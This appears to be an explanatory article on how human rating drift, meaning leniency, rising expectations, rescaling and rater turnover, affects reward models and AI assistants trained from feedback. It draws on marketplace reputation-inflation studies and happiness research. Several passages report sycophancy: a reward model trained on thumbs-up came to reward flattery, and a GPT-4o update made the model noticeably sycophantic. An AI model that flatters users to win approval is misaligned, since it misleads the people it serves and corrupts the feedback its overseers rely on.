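# Drift in human satisfaction ratings and its effects on AI trained from feedback

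## How human ratings become a training signal

Rating drift is a change over time in the scores people give to something that has stayed the same. Researchers have found it in product reviews, patients' reports of their own health, and votes on AI models. Drift matters for AI because companies train assistants such as ChatGPT partly on human approval. People choose between two answers, give scores, or click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training makes the assistant more likely to produce whatever people approved of.

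Suppose someone asks an assistant to explain a clause in a lease and gives its clear, correct reply a thumbs-up. A year later, the same question gets an identical reply, but the rating is a thumbs-down. The user may have stopped giving a thumbs-up out of politeness, may have come to expect more from an assistant, or may now use a thumbs-up to mean "excellent" rather than "fine". The second rating may also have come from a different person. A developer who has only the two ratings cannot tell which of these happened, and may well train on both ratings.

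The standards people use to rate AI can change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tracked blind public votes on AI models that had not changed. In fourteen pairs of models with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Ratings can also drift upward. The paper cites an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality.

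### From a judgement to a behaviour

The standard way to train a model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) divides it into three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers start with a language model that can already follow requests. Next, they collect human judgements of outputs and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people will approve of an output. Finally, in the reinforcement learning step, the policy (the AI system in training, treated as a rule for choosing outputs) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

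No company could have people judge every answer a policy produces during training, so a reward model predicts their judgements instead. The policy is therefore trained on predictions, and the judgements behind them may be weeks or months old. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for this to work: each person has a preference about the response, the task captures that preference, and pooling recovers the true signal where people disagree. A dataset that spans several months also requires that a judgement made in March mean the same thing as an identical judgement made in September.

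For comparisons, meaning choices between two items that a person sees together, developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. Each answer gets a score r, and

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If answer A has a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that a person picks A is about 0.73. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. The algorithm adjusts the model to minimise the average penalty over many thousands of pairs.

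The formula uses only the gap between the scores. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 give the same probability of 0.73, and Lambert notes that adding any constant to every score doesn't change the predictions. So a choice of A over B is no evidence that A is good, and the pair is usable training data even if both answers are wrong.

A thumbs-up rates a single response, so developers train a classifier to predict the probability of a click, given the conversation and the response. If people start clicking less often on the same answers, the probability the classifier is trained to predict also falls, unless the developers rebalance the data. When raters compare two answers instead, a shift that affects both equally cancels out of the comparison formula.

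Human approval is one of several influences on a modern assistant. Lambert places RLHF alongside instruction tuning, where the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Developers also replace some human judgements with AI-generated feedback, though the exact mix used for the leading models isn't public. Human approval matters most for qualities a program can't check, such as tone, style and whether an explanation helped.

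### Who gives which signal

An approval signal here means any human judgement of an AI output that a developer uses for training or for choosing between versions. The people who give these judgements work under quite different conditions.

Most comparisons for training come from paid annotators. A company and a data vendor agree on written instructions, and the vendor delivers the judgements in weekly batches. Lambert says a typical contract runs for six weeks, with the first weeks spent partly on calibration. Annotators often mark how strong their preference is, either on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" or on an eight-point scale that doesn't allow a tie. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a plain A or B before training. Users also make comparisons when a chatbot shows them two replies and asks which is better.

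Numerical scores are less common as a direct training signal. A rater scores a single answer, for example from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("excellent"). This is an absolute rating, meaning that the rater judges the answer against a standard held in mind, the quality an answer must reach before the rater accepts it. Developers can turn scores into comparisons by pairing the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with a lower-scoring one. They also keep scores as background information about the data.

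Users give feedback clicks voluntarily. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes an example from Meta's AI chatbot, where users can press and hold a reply to leave a "Love" reaction. The researchers built a dataset of one million examples, each labeled by whether it received that reaction, and sampled extra positive cases until these made up 10% of the data. Such rebalancing can hide a general fall in clicking. They used the resulting reward model alongside one trained on expert annotators' comparisons and another for safety.

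Finally, developers can use implicit signals, inferring approval from users' behaviour. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger in which one model predicts whether the user will write again within ten minutes, and others predict thumbs, hearts and written feedback. The team found all of these signals noisy and relied mainly on annotators' comparisons. Users tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up came to reward flattery. The team ended up using only the predictions of thumbs-up and continued chat, and only to help select training examples.

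According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. The company also looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns when it tests a candidate model on a small group of users before release. Drift in ratings can therefore affect which version the company releases, even if those ratings are never used for training.

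Annotators' ratings can drift, as users' ratings can. Instructions and calibration should help keep them stable, but annotators also judge AI outputs for hours at a time. Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on a person's preferences among the field's open questions.

### A simple model of a rating

To reason about drift it helps to split a rating into parts. The first part is what the person feels. On a long-standing account of consumer satisfaction, which Chen and colleagues adopt, people judge an experience against what they expected. Call the expected level of quality the reference point:

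felt satisfaction = quality − reference point

The second part is how the feeling becomes a number. Economists who study happiness surveys call this step the reporting function, and Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, describe it as the mapping from an underlying state to a survey response. A simple version is

score = baseline + felt satisfaction + leniency

where the baseline is the point on the scale that the rater uses for "just what I expected", and leniency is whatever the rater adds out of kindness, habit or fear of a row. The straight line is a simplification, though a tolerable one: Kaiser and Lepinteur found in experiments that people's use of such scales is only mildly non-linear. The model also ignores evidence that disappointment weighs more than pleasant surprise.

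Four things can now move the average score while quality stands still.

Lenient reporting changes the last term. The rater privately thinks "3" but gives a 4, and that gap can grow or shrink. A shift in the rater's reference point changes the feeling itself, as when someone who has used better assistants finds an old one disappointing.

Rescaling occurs when a rater's baseline changes but their felt satisfaction does not. In a medical example from *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021), a patient rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. After going through renal colic, which is extremely painful, the patient rates the same back pain at 3. The back hurts as much as before, but the patient now imagines a worse pain at 10. The patient gives both ratings sincerely, whereas a lenient rater knows that the score is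 too high by their own use of the scale.

The fourth source is composition change, meaning a change in who rates or in what they rate. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, found that annotators' mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and that the share of their scores at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81%. In a panel of ten, replacing the harshest of these annotators with the most generous would raise the average by about 0.14, even if no one changed their mind. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions differed widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a shift in what people use a chatbot for will also change its overall approval rate.

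The table applies the model to one answer whose quality is 7 on a hidden ten-point scale. Raters score it from 1 to 5, and each row after the first makes a single change.

| Situation | Reference point | Felt satisfaction | Baseline | Leniency | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 6.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Year two, leniency gone | 6.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Year two, reference point higher | 7.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
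| Year two, scale stretched | 6.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Year two, half the raters new | 6.5 (old), 7.5 (new) | 0.5 (old), −0.5 (new) | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The average drops by half a point in all four rows, and reversing the changes would raise it by the same amount. But people are just as satisfied as before when they become less lenient or the scale stretches, and less satisfied when their reference point rises. In the last row, no individual's satisfaction changes, though the new half of the panel is harder to please. The average alone can't distinguish these situations, so much of the research on drift goes into finding extra information that can.

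The same arithmetic applies to the lease answer. Suppose a reader presses thumbs-up whenever they would give a score of 4 or more. In year one, the reader's standard is therefore a quality of 7.0, which the answer just meets. Removing the leniency, raising the reference point or stretching the scale each raises the standard to 7.5, so the same answer fails. In the composition case, the old raters still approve and the new ones don't, so approval falls from 100% to 50%. If many answers are close to the standard, a half-point change in the average score can come with a very large change in the number of thumbs-up.

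In this model, the reference point, the baseline and the leniency do not affect comparisons. They enter the scores of both answers equally, so subtracting one score from the other leaves only the difference in quality. This holds as long as raters agree on what quality is, and in practice they agree only partly. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the share of comparisons won by the option labelled A varied from 52.8% to 70.0% between annotators.

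Much research on satisfaction assumes these problems away. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) notes that earlier work mostly treated the reporting function as the same for everyone. Under that assumption, a person who reports a higher score must be more satisfied. If the function varies, a 4 from one person can reflect less satisfaction than a 3 from another, or than a 3 from the same person in a different year.

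### Drift, noise and real change

People also contradict themselves for no particular reason. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of AI answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). They were more consistent when they had first called one answer much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%). The sample is small, but three days is a short time for anyone's expectations to change, so most of the inconsistency is probably noise.

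Noise of that kind shrinks as judgements accumulate. If the true approval rate is 80%, the standard error is four percentage points for a sample of 100 independent clicks and 0.4 points for a sample of 10,000. Collecting more clicks does not reduce drift, because drift shifts them in the same direction. Vanier and colleagues make the same distinction in medicine, treating changes like the back-pain patient's as systematic rather than as random measurement error.

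However, inconsistency isn't always random. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings shifted by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random errors should have largely cancelled out, so a developer can't assume that careless ratings are harmless just because the dataset is large.

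Ratings can also change because the product did, and this has to be ruled out too. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that compared two versions of ChatGPT's underlying model, released three months apart in 2023, and found large differences in how they handled the same tasks. A starker case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI began to withdraw within days after finding that it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Someone who liked ChatGPT in the middle of that month and disliked it at the end may have applied the same standard to two different systems.

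Engineers face this problem with physical instruments. The vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology defines *instrumental drift* as a change over time in an instrument's reading that comes from the instrument rather than from a change in the quantity it measures. Engineers usually check for drift by measuring something known to be constant, such as a reference weight on a scale. For AI ratings, the equivalent is a frozen reference, an unchanged model or answer that people rate again in each period.

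Whether a raised reference point counts as drift depends on what the rating is supposed to measure. If the target is the quality of the answer, the lower score is drift, since the answer is as good as it was, but if the target is people's satisfaction, the lower score is correct because they are less satisfied. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* reports that the US National Research Council made a similar distinction for well-being surveys, counting changes that come from adaptation to new circumstances as true changes and changes in a respondent's internal scale as measurement error. A developer who collects thumbs-up clicks usually wants each click to measure both quality and satisfaction, but a raised reference point lowers satisfaction without changing quality.

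## Why ratings rise on marketplaces without better service

The best-documented case of upward drift comes from an online labour market where employers hire people for remote jobs such as programming, graphic design and data entry. Employers there gave finished jobs an average of 3.74 stars out of 5 at the start of 2007 and 4.85 by May 2016. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found in *Reputation Inflation* that employers had given higher ratings without being more satisfied, and that this inflation accounted for much of the rise.

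One explanation is that a bad rating harms the worker, and part of that harm, the rating's "reflected cost", falls back on the employer as guilt, complaints or lost cooperation. Whether to expect the same inflation in ratings of AI depends on how good this explanation is and whether anything like it applies when the rated party is a machine.

### Nine years of rising scores

Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) describe the data most fully in an April 2020 draft. When a contract ended, the website asked the employer for a written comment and scores from 1 to 5 on six aspects of the job, such as skills, communication and keeping to schedule. It combined the scores into a weighted average. Of the employers who could leave feedback, 81.8% did. Neither side saw the other's rating before giving its own, so a worker couldn't retaliate for a bad rating by giving one back.

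Most of the rise came from perfect scores. The share of contracts rated exactly five stars grew from 33% at the start of the data to 85% at the end. (The draft describes this as six years of growth, but the data run from 2007 to 2016.) Ratings rose fastest early on, by about half a star in 2007 alone.

Average scores also rose on four other marketplaces: a rival labour market, a home-sharing site, a site for renting out a durable asset, and a service that sends customers a nearby provider. These increases were smaller, a few tenths of a star at most. Home-sharing guests seldom return to the same place, and customers of the provider service don't choose who they get, so the increases on those two sites can't come from people finding someone they like and hiring them again. The researchers measured inflation only in the first labour market, so better service could still explain some or all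 of the increase on the other four sites.

A change in who was hiring, or for what, might also have raised the average. Filippas and colleagues checked this by plotting the scores separately for first-time and experienced employers, first-time and experienced workers, new and repeat pairings, jobs under $100 and over $1,000, and the two most common kinds of task. Every group showed much the same rise, so a shift towards repeat hires or easily pleased types of customer can't explain the growth, at least among the types they tested.

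However, the first-time employers of 2015 in these plots are not the same people as those of 2007, and later arrivals may have been more generous from the start. The researchers partly addressed this by measuring how far each person's stars exceeded the tone of their written comments, for everyone who left feedback in January and February 2009. Employers with a large gap were no more likely than others to stay on the site. That makes selective departure an unlikely cause, but it provides little evidence about who joined.

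### Separating leniency from satisfaction

Better workers, better search tools or lower prices would also raise scores by making employers happier, so rising scores alone are not evidence of inflation. The researchers couldn't observe satisfaction directly, so they looked for a second measure of it that employers had less reason to inflate, and tracked the gap between that measure and the scores.

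One such measure was a private rating, in which the website asked employers for a time whether they would hire the same person again for a similar project. It promised not to show the answer to workers or other employers. About 15% chose "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% gave three stars or lower in public over the same period. Of the employers who privately answered "definitely not", 28.4% gave the worker four or more stars in public. Careless clicking probably doesn't explain this, because it would have produced errors in both directions, and more than 95% of those who answered "definitely yes" gave a public score in the top bracket.

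In June 2014 the website replaced this question with a 0-to-10 rating of how likely the employer was to recommend the worker. From then until February 2015 the average private score fell, while the average public score rose slightly. The same employers gave both scores for the same jobs, so a change in who hired whom can't explain why the averages moved in opposite directions.

The private scores may have drifted too, since employers who had come to expect more would give lower scores for work of the same quality. But rising expectations would not lead employers to give more stars in public, so something other than satisfaction was still raising the public scores. The main weakness of this evidence is that it covers only nine months of a nine-year rise.

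Written comments cover the whole period. They should inflate less than star ratings, because a worker finds it harder to complain about the tone of a sentence than about a missing star, and because the website didn't average comments or display them prominently. Filippas and colleagues trained a text model on 1,492 early reviews to predict the star rating from the words, then applied it to later reviews. Its prediction estimates how many stars an early employer would have given with the same comment.

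The actual average rose from 3.96 to 4.86, a gain of 0.90 stars. The predicted average reached only 4.25. Warmer comments therefore accompanied 0.29 stars of the gain, and the other 0.61 had no counterpart in the text:

inflation's share = (4.86 − 4.25) / (4.86 − 3.96) ≈ 68%

The draft reports that inflation accounts for 67.7% of the rise in ratings, or 56.6% when the researchers trained the model on 10,555 reviews from a later period instead. Another version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), puts the share at 35–45% or more, and a December 2020 draft puts it at "more than 50%". The abstract of the published article has only "much of the observed increase", which is the safest wording to use.

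The estimates vary with the reviews used to train the model to score comments. The method can also err in either direction. Comments inflate too, with "great" replacing "good", and the method counts some of that inflation as satisfaction, so the researchers treat their figures as lower bounds.

But a text model that detects tone imperfectly will make predictions too close to the average of its training reviews. If employers really became happier, its predictions would rise too little, and the method would count the shortfall as inflation. If the model picked up only 80% of any real change, the 0.29 stars would represent about 0.36 stars of extra satisfaction, and inflation's share would drop from 68% to about 60%. Inflation would still explain most of the rise, but the exact figures are unreliable.

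In the simplest test, which used no model, the researchers compared the stars that went with short sentences employers had written in both 2008 and 2015. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Praise such as "would hire again" also came with higher scores in 2015.

Some of this may be rescaling. Uber and Lyft riders widely understand anything below five stars as a bad rating, and an employer who has learned a similar convention can give five stars for adequate work in good faith. Rescaling can't explain why some employers publicly gave top marks to people they had privately ruled out hiring again, because those employers didn't think the work was adequate. Leniency and rescaling probably reinforced each other, since five stars can come to mean "fine" when many people give them out of kindness.

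### What a bad rating costs the person who gives it

Reflected cost explains why ratings are high but not, by itself, why they keep rising, since a constant cost would raise scores only once. Filippas and colleagues therefore built a model in which the cost of a bad rating depends on how other employers rate.

Workers are either strong, and do a job well with probability q_H, or weak, and do it well with a lower probability q_L. A share θ of workers are strong. The employer sees how the job turned out and posts a good or bad rating. The next employer sees only that rating and pays what a worker with that rating is worth on average. A bad rating therefore costs the worker Δw, the difference in pay between the two ratings.

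After a bad job, an employer who reports it truthfully gains b, which could be the satisfaction of honesty or standing as a reliable reviewer. The employer also bears a fraction c of the worker's loss, and c differs from one employer to another. An employer hides the bad experience if

b ≤ c·Δw.

Let p be the share of employers who would report a bad job truthfully. Working out what each rating tells the next employer gives

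Δw(p) = θ(1−θ)(q_H − q_L)² / (k − p·k²), where k = θ(1−q_H) + (1−θ)(1−q_L).

Here k is the probability that a randomly chosen worker does a bad job.

Suppose half the workers are strong (θ = 0.5) and succeed 90% of the time, while the weaker half succeed 50% of the time. Then k = 0.3, and the numerator is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.04. If every employer is honest, p = 1 and Δw = 0.04 / 0.21 ≈ 0.19. If b is 0.08 and c is spread evenly between 0 and 1, employers prefer honesty only when their c is below 0.08 / 0.19 = 0.42, so the other 58% would rather hide a bad job.

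Once some of them do, a good rating is worth less, because it may cover a bad job. A bad rating is as damaging as before, since only an honest employer ever gives one. The pay gap narrows, which makes honesty cheaper and tempts some employers back to it. The market settles where the share of honest employers matches the share for whom honesty pays:

p = 0.08 / Δw(p) = 0.6 − 0.18p, so p ≈ 0.51.

If everyone rated honestly, 70% of ratings would be good. Instead, the share settles at about 85%, although the work is the same. If employers reconsider how they rate only after a bad job of their own, the share rises gradually, from 70% to 75%, then 79%, then 81%, in shrinking steps. The real scores also rose quickly at first and then levelled off.

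The outcome depends heavily on how the cost compares with the benefit of honesty. If b were 0.2, everyone would do better by being honest, and ratings wouldn't inflate. If it were 0.02, only about 14% of employers would report a bad job truthfully. The researchers expect ratings to be mostly honest on sites such as Yelp, where customers rate businesses and enjoy being known as good reviewers, and mostly inflated on Uber and eBay.

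The formula doesn't match part of the researchers' explanation. They say a given low score does more harm as ratings inflate, which pushes ratings higher still. In the model, the harm falls as honesty falls, from 0.19 to about 0.16 in the example, which is why scores level off.

A low score can become steadily more harmful to the worker only if there are more than two possible scores. Four stars was an ordinary result when a third of contracts earned five, but when 85% do, a four puts the worker in the bottom 15%. An employer who would once have given a four without guilt may now give a five instead. This explanation is plausible and fits the near-disappearance of middling scores, but the two-score model doesn't prove it.

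The two versions also differ on how much information ratings keep. Horton told INFORMS, in *Five-Star Rating?* (2022), that reputation systems "sow the seeds of their own irrelevance". In the two-score model, however, ratings lose only some of their value before the loss stops. The data show a large loss by 2016. Differences between workers accounted for 68% of the variation in scores early on, but only 30% by the end. That calculation assumes workers' abilities stayed equally spread out, which nobody can check from the ratings alone.

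### When private ratings became public

The website then made a change that tested the explanation. In March 2015, after collecting private ratings for ten months, it announced that it would use them to compute a new score for each worker's public profile. It updated the score only after a worker received five new ratings, so the worker usually couldn't tell which employer had given which rating.

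If employers inflated public ratings only because they feared retaliation from workers, their private ratings should have stayed candid, since those were still nearly anonymous. If employers also disliked harming a worker's prospects, private ratings should have started to rise.

The private ratings began climbing at once, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. Filippas and colleagues measured the gap between each private rating and the rating their text model predicted from the comment. Across about 900,000 contracts, the gap widened by 0.13 points on the ten-point scale. In a sample that left out the heaviest users, it widened by 0.17 points, and by 0.14 when they compared each employer with their own earlier ratings. Most of the change therefore came from the same people rating differently; the plots of first-time employers could not show this. In their preferred version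 of the analysis, the gap jumped by 0.07 points and then grew by about 0.01 a month, which would be a total increase of 0.2 points after a year.

Reflected cost predicts this rise, and the rise despite near-anonymity suggests that guilt is a large part of that cost. The draft cites an experiment on Airbnb, the home-sharing site, that supports this. Hosts and guests couldn't see each other's reviews until both had written one, and the share of five-star ratings fell by only 1.2%.

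The effect is small, though, at about 8% of the ordinary spread in the gap, and the website changed the rule for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group. The researchers also raise the possibility that workers started telling employers that the private score now counted, or offering to fix bad work in exchange for a better score. Employers would then have been responding to pressure from workers as well as to their own conscience. Either way, ratings rose once they had consequences for the person rated.

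### Whether ratings of AI rise for the same reason

Most of the model does not apply when a chatbot takes the worker's place. A thumbs-down doesn't reduce anyone's wages, and usually only the company sees it. Δw is therefore zero, so anyone who gets even slight satisfaction from honesty will report a bad answer. The penalty for a low score also can't grow as others inflate their ratings, because the next user doesn't look up earlier ratings before deciding what an answer is worth.

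Filippas and colleagues expect little inflation in ratings of products such as films, and average product ratings on some retail sites fall over time. The blind votes on unchanged AI models, which became harsher between 2023 and 2024, are consistent with this, since a voter who rejects both answers harms no one. The main cause of marketplace inflation, reluctance to harm the person being rated, therefore looks weak for ordinary feedback on an assistant.

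Ratings of products can also inflate. Janssen and Ribar (2025), in *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market*, studied about 5.45 million English-language reviews from Vivino, a wine rating and shopping platform. The average rating rose from 3.67 in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020, while the rating predicted from the review text stayed at about 3.77. Fear of retaliation is unlikely to explain the rise, since few drinkers have reason to worry about how a winemaker will respond to a three-star rating. Scores rose more among reviewers with many followers (by 0.20) than among other reviewers (by 0.15), even though those with many followers might be expected to protect a reputation for accuracy.

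For the wine data, the researchers collected at most the 100 most recent reviews of each wine. Popular wines reach that limit with recent reviews, so the reviews from early years come disproportionately from wines that few people review. Because popular wines tend to score higher on Vivino, some of the rise in ratings may come from a change in which wines are in the sample. The comments didn't become warmer, as they should have if popular wines were simply better, but drinkers may give a well-known wine extra stars without describing it more kindly.

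Ratings can also rise because criticism takes more effort than praise. Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars* reported that riders would have to explain any rating below five stars. A chatbot that asks for a reason after a thumbs-down but not after a thumbs-up discourages criticism in the same way. The approval rate would rise once, when the company introduces the form, and then stay level unless the form changed again.

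Reviewers on a marketplace also learn from one another. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?* found that newcomers inflate their ratings less, and that many reviewers later go through an "inflator" phase as they settle into a platform's community. It attributes this pattern to reciprocity. Someone who gives a thumbs up or down in a private chat rarely sees how others rate and owes them nothing, so this cause should be weaker for AI as well.

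The company that runs the ratings may also gain from inflating them. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) uses a theoretical model to show that a platform that earns commission on sales has an incentive to inflate its sellers' reputations. An AI developer that trains on ratings has a reason to want honest ones, but a team that has to report a high approval rate every quarter may prefer inflated ones, and can raise the rate by asking for feedback when users are pleased.

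Sellers can also push ratings up. *Harvesting Ratings* examines how firms' pursuit of good ratings inflates their reputations and makes the ratings less informative. The closest equivalent in AI is training a model to win approval. That training changes the model's answers, so the resulting rise in approval isn't drift in the ratings.

Reflected cost could still arise in some AI settings, most plainly where a rating might affect a person. A customer who can't tell whether a support chat came from software or an employee has the usual reasons to be kind, as does someone who gives a public star rating to a chatbot that an individual built and sells.

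Politeness could have a similar effect even when no person is being rated. The thumbs-up that Nie and colleagues noticed at the end of conversations may sometimes be more a way of saying goodbye than a judgment of quality. In the model of a rating, this is leniency, which causes drift only if the amount changes. Ratings would fall if people became less polite as chatbots grew familiar, and rise if more lifelike voices made people more polite.

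Users of companion systems, which people talk to as friends or partners, may have more at stake. Someone attached to a character might hesitate to mark it down for fear of hurting it or prompting the company to change it. The second fear has some basis, since developers do use feedback to change their models. Such a user would behave much like an employer who wants to keep a worker's goodwill, and ratings could rise as attachment deepens. This rise would be hard to distinguish from one caused by greater satisfaction, because attached users may also enjoy the conversations more.

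Paid annotators face a different risk when they give low ratings, because someone may be scoring their work. For example, a data vendor might compare each annotator's scores with the majority's and drop people who disagree too often. If 80% of answers are rated "acceptable", that is the safe rating for any answer an annotator is unsure about. When enough annotators choose it for that reason, the share rises to 90%, and rating an answer "unacceptable" becomes even riskier.

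In the two-score marketplace, hiding bad experiences reduced the penalty for honesty, which limited the inflation. Here, every safe verdict increases the penalty for the next dissent. Ratings could also drift downward if the vendor's checks mostly catch annotators who overlooked a mistake, making "unacceptable" the safe choice. In both cases, the developer would see agreement between annotators rise and could easily mistake this for better data.

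## Whether satisfaction fades or the scale moves

Even an honest rater can give the same thing a lower score a year later. One possible reason is hedonic adaptation, in which people get used to what they have, so improvements please them less over time and losses hurt less. Another is rescaling, in which people feel the same as before but have changed what they mean by the numbers. Happiness researchers have debated these two explanations for decades. Most of their evidence concerns people's lives as a whole, which are much harder to score than a chatbot's reply, but in both cases the rater has to turn a feeling into a number.

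### How a reference point moves

In the 1940s, the psychologist Harry Helson proposed adaptation-level theory, a mathematical account of adaptation. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018) explain it using weights in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*. A person's adaptation level is the weight that feels neither heavy nor light, calculated as a weighted geometric mean of everything the person has lifted before. Someone who has lifted 1 kg and 4 kg, counted equally, has an adaptation level of 2 kg (the square root of 1 × 4), so a 3 kg parcel feels heavy. After two more lifts of 16 kg each, the level rises to about 5.7 kg, and the same parcel feels light.

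Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied this idea to pleasure in 1971. They argued that an experience pleases people if it is better than their adaptation level and disappoints them if it is worse, and that it then becomes part of the level by which they judge the next one. The pleasure of a pay rise therefore fades, and only a constant supply of new improvements would keep anyone happy, which they called the hedonic treadmill. They concluded from this that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood". People also compare themselves with others, so a rise can disappoint someone whose colleagues got more.

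In Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, people judge a new experience by where it falls between the worst and best so far and by how many earlier experiences it beats, rather than by comparing it with the average. One superb experience barely changes a long-run average, but it can greatly extend the range. If the theory holds for chatbots, a single brilliant reply could make ordinary good replies less satisfying to a user.

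Richard Oliver's expectation-confirmation theory, from 1980, brought the moving reference point into consumer research. A buyer expects a certain level of performance, uses the product, and is pleased or disappointed by the difference. Expectations can come from advertising or other people as well as from experience, so a product announcement could raise the reference point before anyone has tried the product. Oliver also gave expectations a direct effect, because people who expect something to be good tend to judge it more favourably. A simple version is

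satisfaction = a × expectation + b × (performance − expectation).

Raising the expectation by one unit changes satisfaction by a − b, so higher expectations reduce satisfaction only if the comparison (b) outweighs the direct effect (a). The simpler model of a rating, in which felt satisfaction is quality minus the reference point, leaves out the direct effect and so may exaggerate how much rising expectations reduce satisfaction.

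### How far people adapt

The best-known evidence for adaptation is a 1978 study by Brickman and two colleagues. They concluded that lottery winners were no happier than other people, and many psychologists took the study to show that people with paraplegia were only a little less happy. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) reexamined the data in *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* and found that the people with paraplegia were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the comparison group, a difference most psychologists would consider large.

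Studies that follow the same people for years show more clearly how long changes in satisfaction last. In a large German survey, life satisfaction rose around the time of marriage and soon fell back. Widowed people recovered almost completely after about eight years. People who divorced or lost their jobs reported lasting changes. In two national surveys, people who became disabled reported moderate to large drops in satisfaction and recovered very little over the next seven years or so.

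Diener and colleagues therefore kept the idea of adaptation but revised the treadmill theory. Most people return to a mildly happy baseline, not a neutral one, and the baseline varies between people, partly because of temperament. It can also change, and over 17 years, 24% of the German respondents moved significantly from their level in the first five years. After the same event, some people adapt and others do not.

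If approval of AI works similarly, a better assistant could make its users permanently more satisfied, though perhaps by less than their first reactions suggested. Two people who used it equally often might also end up with different reference points.

But these studies rely on people's own scores. A widow whose score rises from 5 back to 7 may have recovered, or she may now give a 7 to the same level of satisfaction she would once have rated a 5. A researcher who counts the rise as adaptation has to assume that her scale did not change.

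### Why flat scores fit both accounts

The dispute over that assumption centres on the Easterlin paradox, which the economist Richard Easterlin described in 1974. At any one time, richer people report greater life satisfaction than poorer people, yet decades of economic growth seem to leave a country's average score almost unchanged. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) assembled American surveys from 1959 to 2008, a period in which income per person nearly tripled. The average score on a ladder from 0 ("the worst possible life") to 10 ("the best possible life") rose from about 6.6 to 7.1, and this small rise coincided with changes in the source of the surveys.

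Easterlin explained the flat scores by adaptation: as incomes grew, so did the income people felt they needed. Prati and Senik write this account and its rival as

adaptation: score = f(h(c, c̄))

rescaling: score = f(h(c), c̄)

where c is a person's circumstances, c̄ their aspirations, h the feeling and f the rule for reporting it. Under adaptation, aspirations change the feeling itself. Under rescaling, they change only the report.

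Scores alone can't settle the matter, as the simple model of a rating makes clear. Putting its two parts together gives

score = quality − reference point + baseline + leniency.

Raising the reference point by one has the same effect on the score as lowering the baseline by one. Suppose an assistant's quality improves from 6 to 7 on a hidden ten-point scale, while its average rating stays at 3.5 out of 5. In the first year the reference point is 5.5, the baseline is 3 and there is no leniency, so felt satisfaction is 0.5. If the reference point then rises to 6.5, felt satisfaction stays at 0.5, and users get no more pleasure from the better assistant. If the baseline falls to 2 instead, felt satisfaction triples to 1.5, but the ratings don't show the gain because the score is still 3.5. Collecting more years of scores wouldn't help, because either explanation can fit any series that the other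 can.

A study of migrants shows how this can happen outside a model. New Zealand uses a lottery to choose among Tongans who apply for certain visas, and the winners' real incomes typically rise considerably. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data for Welfare Analysis* (Fabian, 2021) describes a survey in which winners and losers placed themselves on a ten-step ladder from the poorest to the rich. The migrants placed themselves no higher than the applicants who had lost. Yet when asked where they had stood in Tonga, they chose a position 0.75 steps below their current one. They knew they had become better off, but the ladder they had in mind now included New Zealanders. The question was about wealth, so the answers don't show how the migrants felt about the change.

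### Testing how people use the scale

Researchers can look for rescaling by having people rate many things at once. Patients with a chronic illness usually rate life with that illness more highly than healthy people do. If this is only because patients use the scale more generously, they should rate everything more highly and rank the illness where healthy people do. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues tested this in *Are They Really That Happy?* (2008) with 265 people who had lung disease, 366 who had diabetes and 456 who had neither. Everyone rated the quality of life in 25 situations on a scale from 0 to 100. The situations ran from dandruff to paralysis from the neck down and included both diseases.

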